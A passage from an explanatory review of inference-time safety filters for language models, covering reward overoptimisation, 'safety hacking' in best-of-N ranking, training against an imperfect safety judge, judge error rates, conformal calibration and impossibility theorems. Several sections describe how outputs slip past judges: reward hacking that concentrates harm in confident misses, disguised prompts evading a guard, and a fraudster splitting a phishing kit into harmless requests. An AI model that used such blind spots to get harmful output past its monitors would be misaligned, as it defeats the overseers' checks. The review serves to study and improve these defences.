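K is the permitted divergence from the original model, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however a developer uses the comparisons. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the score. More data raises the limit slowly. If pM increases from a thousand to a million, the limit rises by 38%.

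The theorem assumes that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, which the rewards of real answers aren't. But in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula with the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Both papers studied general preferences, not harm, and both maximised the score. A barrier only needs the score to stay under a threshold, and a safety filter is designed to achieve this with the smallest change, which should leave less room for exploiting errors in the score. But small changes add up over a text. If a token filter like Miyaoka and Inoue's keeps 99% of the probability at each of 30 tokens, the total divergence is 0.3. If it keeps only half each time, the total is 20.8, about twice that of choosing the best of 60,000 answers. The comparison is rough, since Gao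 and colleagues found that different methods use up divergence at very different rates, but it suggests that a filter is safest to rely on when it seldom has to act.

### Ranking the texts that pass

Many systems filter answers for safety and then rank the rest by helpfulness. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how the ranking can undo much of the filtering. They use "safety hacking" to mean that the system selects an answer that passes the learned safety check but is unsafe.

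Suppose 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward score than any safe draft. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws at least one of them. For N drafts, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for one draft, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A developer would draw more drafts to improve quality, but doing so makes the output less safe, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

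The result depends on how the reward model ranks the unsafe drafts. If it ranked them the same way as safe ones, their share of the selected answers would not change with N. But a full answer to a harmful request often follows the request better than a refusal does, a conflict that led Dai and colleagues to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In language-model experiments, Wachi and colleagues found that a wrongly admitted answer became more likely to outrank every safe one as N grew, and that this drove the rise in safety hacking.

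One remedy is to limit how strongly the system favours some passed drafts over others. Wachi and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C, which is 1 if the system picks a passed draft at random and 2 if it picks at random from the better half. With an unsafe share u among the passed drafts, the unsafe share of selected answers is at most:

u + √((C − 1) · u · (1 − u))

For u = 1% and C = 2, the bound is about 11%, however many drafts the system draws. It covers every selection method with that C, so it can be loose for a particular method. Picking from the better half, for example, can at most double the unsafe share, to 2%. Lowering C to 1 still leaves the original 1%, because gentler ranking doesn't remove unsafe drafts that passed the filter.

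The theorems assume that the system draws complete answers independently, so they don't cover token filters or InferenceGuard's block-by-block search.

### Safety judges used as rewards

Training a model against a harmfulness score is a harder test of the score. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to get low harm probabilities from Jev, a commercial safety judge. Jev is designed for a two-stage check in which a stronger language model reviews only Jev's low-confidence verdicts. The danger is therefore a "confident miss", a harmful answer that Jev passes with a confidence of at least 0.93, because it would skip the second check.

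Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) in a human-labelled test set and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the required confidence to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9%, but the stronger model then had to review 63% of all answers instead of 19.4%.

During training, a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, counted the harmful answers. With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, clearly in seven and inconclusively in four. In a version that also rewarded helpfulness, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the Llama model dropped from 28.7% to 3.3% or less. So optimising against an imperfect judge did not simply shift the harm into answers where the judge failed to detect it.

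In most runs, however, confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers and the judge misses 100 of them. If training removes 95% of the answers the judge catches and half of those it misses, 45 caught answers and 50 missed ones remain. Total harm has fallen by about 90%, but the judge now misses more than half of what remains, up from a tenth. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a harmful request got a safe answer, even though the model is much safer.

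The form of the reward also mattered. When Lee and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward, which gave full marks to any answer with a harm probability under 0.5, the amount of confidently passed harm rose in both runs. This reward is the most like a plain threshold of those they tested, so barrier methods may have the same problem, although two runs on one model are little evidence. When the guard model WildGuard provided the reward instead of Jev, one of two runs showed a similar rise, but only according to a second reference model.

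All these counts depend on the reference models, which also make mistakes. Two people labelled 200 answers from the end of training. They judged only 13.3% of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged to be harmful, so Qwen3Guard's count probably overstates how much harm got past Jev. The audit also found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and no language-model judge, even the strongest tested, caught more than one of them.

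### When the graders are wrong too

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several widely used safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to attack prompts. On a balanced subset, the judges often did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which BarrierSteer and CARE relied on, was right on 45% of answers in one setting and 58% in another. Changing the threshold didn't help much, because the scores barely separated harmful from harmless answers.

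The paper's title overstates the result for general use, because the team labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Obvious refusals, which most judges would classify correctly, therefore hardly appear in the data, and the study provides little evidence about harmful answers that judges miss. Its clearest finding is that most of the flags were false alarms, as people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers as harmful. An attack that tries thousands of variations until a judge flags an answer as harmful will collect the judge's mistakes. The same selection effect makes a filter collect the opposite mistake, harmful answers judged safe.

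A published attack success rate can be too high because the attack exploited the grading classifier's tendency to mark some harmless outputs as harmful, or too low because the defence exploited its failure to detect some harmful ones. An underestimate is most likely when the same classifier both filters and grades the outputs, as Abdulkadir acknowledges about his own experiment.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

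A developer can test the second claim by choosing the threshold with labelled texts that played no part in training the classifier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that turns such texts into a guarantee. For a filter that either makes an error on a case or doesn't, it says to pick the loosest threshold for which:

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

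Here n is the number of labelled calibration cases. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the filter may make at most 9 errors. The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as an error, which makes at most 10 errors in 1,000 cases. If the unseen case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being an error is at most 1%. For a target of one in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 cases, even if the filter makes no errors on them.

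Even a poor classifier can meet the target under this rule, but the threshold will be so strict that the filter blocks most harmless text as well. The rule itself is not needlessly strict, since the expected error rate in this example is at least 0.8% for continuous scores and independent cases.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on which cases the developer collects. If the 999 cases are everyday drafts and only 5 are harmful, a filter that passes everything makes 5 errors and meets the target. Calibrating on harmful texts alone is more informative, because the 1% then limits the miss rate, which is the share of harmful texts that pass. The share of passed texts that are harmful can still be much higher. If 90% of drafts are harmful and the stricter threshold also flags 30% of harmless ones, a 1% miss rate means that 11% of passed texts are harmful.

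The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- The calibration cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An attacker who studies the filter and writes a new kind of prompt breaks this assumption.
- The model must stay fixed, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) spells out for losses that involve a trained model. If a developer retrains the classifier on the calibration cases, the guarantee lapses.
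- The loss must be bounded, and a stricter setting must never make it larger.

The last assumption, that lowering τ never increases the loss, holds for a filter that blocks finished drafts, because a lower τ can only block more of them. It may fail for token filters and steering, where a lower τ changes what the model writes and might produce harmful wording that the classifier misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by giving each case the worst loss that occurs at the chosen setting or any stricter one. For a steering method, a developer would have to regenerate every calibration answer at each of those settings.

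The limit also applies only to an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case, so an unlucky set of calibration cases can produce a threshold with a higher error rate. In a medical test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, software marked growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of their pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits must have exceeded the target even though the average met it. As with limits on the mean cost, the miss rate on one topic can also be much higher than the average.

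The language example in *Conformal Risk Control* limits errors in the wording of answers, not harm. In related work on language-model safety, Chittepu and colleagues also reserved data for their test of the mean cost, and Einbinder and colleagues chose their filter's threshold on a separate set of safe answers.

### A framework with reserved safety labels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, make reserved labels part of the system itself. Their framework applies to any AI model whose outputs must satisfy a constraint with a probability that the user specifies. For a chatbot, it works like this:

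1. The language model writes 16 candidate answers.
2. A smaller classifier marks each one as harmful or harmless.
3. The framework looks up how often such a verdict was wrong on the reserved examples, which the paper calls internal test data. From this it estimates the probability that the candidate is harmful.
4. It chooses among the candidates whose estimated probability is below the user's limit. If there are none, it answers, "Sorry, I can't answer this question."

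Step 3 uses the classifier's measured record instead of its own confidence, as the second claim requires. In the chatbot test, the framework also treats all permitted candidates as equally good, which avoids the ranking problem that Wachi and colleagues describe.

The reserved examples also influence the classifier's training, which would normally make them useless as a test. Kim and colleagues therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the probability of harm, a step they call conservative testing, and prove that the limit then holds under stated conditions.

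Tests of the framework covered production planning, a simulated robot and a chatbot. With 10 million reserved examples, the robot's collision rate fell below one in 10,000, which no competing method reached. The chatbot test used OPT-1.3B, a small, old language model. Its answers stayed within the specified limits, and the framework produced up to three times fewer unsafe answers than earlier methods at similar performance.

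In that test, however, a pretrained cost model, not people, supplied the labels. The experiment therefore shows only that the framework can keep a small classifier's errors within limits when they are measured against those labels, including any mistakes in them.

Labels from people would fix this, but they are expensive, and a developer may need a great many. Kim and colleagues prove that the number required grows no faster than a constant times (1/error rate)^D, where D is the number of input dimensions. With D at 10, halving the error rate could take 1,024 times as many examples, and text has far more than ten dimensions. This is an upper limit, so the actual requirement may be much lower. In the chatbot test, results improved as the reserved data grew.

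### Harmless pieces

Even a classifier that never mislabelled a text would let some harm through. Glukhov and co-authors pointed out that someone can combine harmless pieces into something harmful. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter in the style of a bank, then for common reasons why banks contact customers, and then for the code of a login page. Each answer is useful to many honest people and deserves a low score, but together they are most of what the fraudster needs to steal passwords.

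A barrier that scores the whole conversation might detect the combination, but the fraudster can avoid it by asking each question in a new conversation, from another account or on a competitor's chatbot. The developer could lower the threshold until the filter blocks one of the pieces, but then honest users would lose that piece too. Better labels don't help, because each piece is correctly labeled "harmless" and the harm comes from the combination, which the filter never scores.

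### Harmful text that no efficient filter can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit. Their main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computing time. Two of the theorems bear directly on filters:

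| | Prompt filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter sees | The prompt | The prompt and the answer |
| Limit on its computation | Much faster than the language model | May run longer than the language model, but must be efficient |
| Conclusion | For some language model, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones | For some language model and some standard of harm, no such filter can distinguish the harmful answers from another model's ordinary ones |

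The first theorem also requires the innocent prompts to be varied enough. Other theorems cover language models that cooperate with malicious users, and filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

These theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that current chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their first theorem may behave in a contrived way. In the output theorem, they also construct the standard of harm, so the result doesn't show that ordinary harms such as bomb instructions are undetectable. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in an Ethereum contract that had looked like a theoretical oddity.

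The first theorem's central assumption is that the filter is much weaker than the model, which is common in practice. A guard model is usually smaller than the model it protects, so the larger model may understand a disguised request that the guard can't decode. The classical Chinese prompts that got past Sangfor's guard may have worked this way. A developer could use a guard as capable as the chatbot, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then need the untrusted model.

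Some researchers conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their conclusion applies to token filters that rely on a separate classifier, but not to methods such as BarrierSteer, which read the model's hidden states. This is a reason to study such methods, but it isn't evidence that their learned barriers detect actual harm.

### A barrier as one layer

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and still use them. Tran and colleagues describe methods that act during generation as "a complementary layer of defense" alongside safety training. On this view, a barrier is useful if it stops some harm that would otherwise get through and has acceptable drawbacks, even if it guarantees nothing. Most security measures work this way, and the results of Lee and colleagues support this view, because the model they trained against an imperfect judge became much safer.

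How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same texts as the others. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful texts, only 1% gets past both when their errors are independent, but 10% does when they miss the same texts. Lee and colleagues measured this overlap for real judges. Jev confidently missed 30 of the 267 harmful answers, and Llama Guard 3 missed about as many. With independent errors, the two would have shared about 3 misses, but they shared 15. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Jev would have halved the confident misses, from 11.2% to 5.6%, instead of cutting them by about nine-tenths. WildGuard also missed 16 of Jev's 30.

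*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar overlap in judges' errors. For several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that all the other judges had misclassified. Stacking several classifiers may therefore add less protection than their separate test results suggest, particularly if developers trained them on similar data. A different kind of safeguard, such as a limit on how many requests an account can make, seems more likely to fail on different cases.

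To test the defenders' claim, researchers would have to measure what a barrier adds to a system that already has its other defences on. Most barrier experiments compare the same model with and without the barrier. Suppose the existing defences let 5% of attacks through, and a barrier alone stops 90% of attacks. The combination might let through 0.5% or still 5%, and researchers can't tell which by testing each separately. The test should also use attackers who know about the barrier and have time to adapt to it, because BarrierSteer's near-perfect results on Gemma disappeared against such attackers.

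People would need to label a random sample of the texts that pass to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier misses. This is tedious when nearly all of them are harmless, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives that as its reason for labelling only flagged answers. The number of labels needed is manageable, though. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen passed texts and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of passed texts are harmful. They would need separate samples for everyday use and for attacks, and new ones whenever the model or the classifier changed.

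Labels that mark text as harmful don't measure harm to people. For common abuses such as fraud, a company could switch the barrier on for a random half of its accounts and compare the confirmed cases of abuse in each half. Fraudsters who opened several accounts would blur the difference. For a rare catastrophe, such as an attack with a chemical weapon, the trial would almost certainly record no cases in either half.
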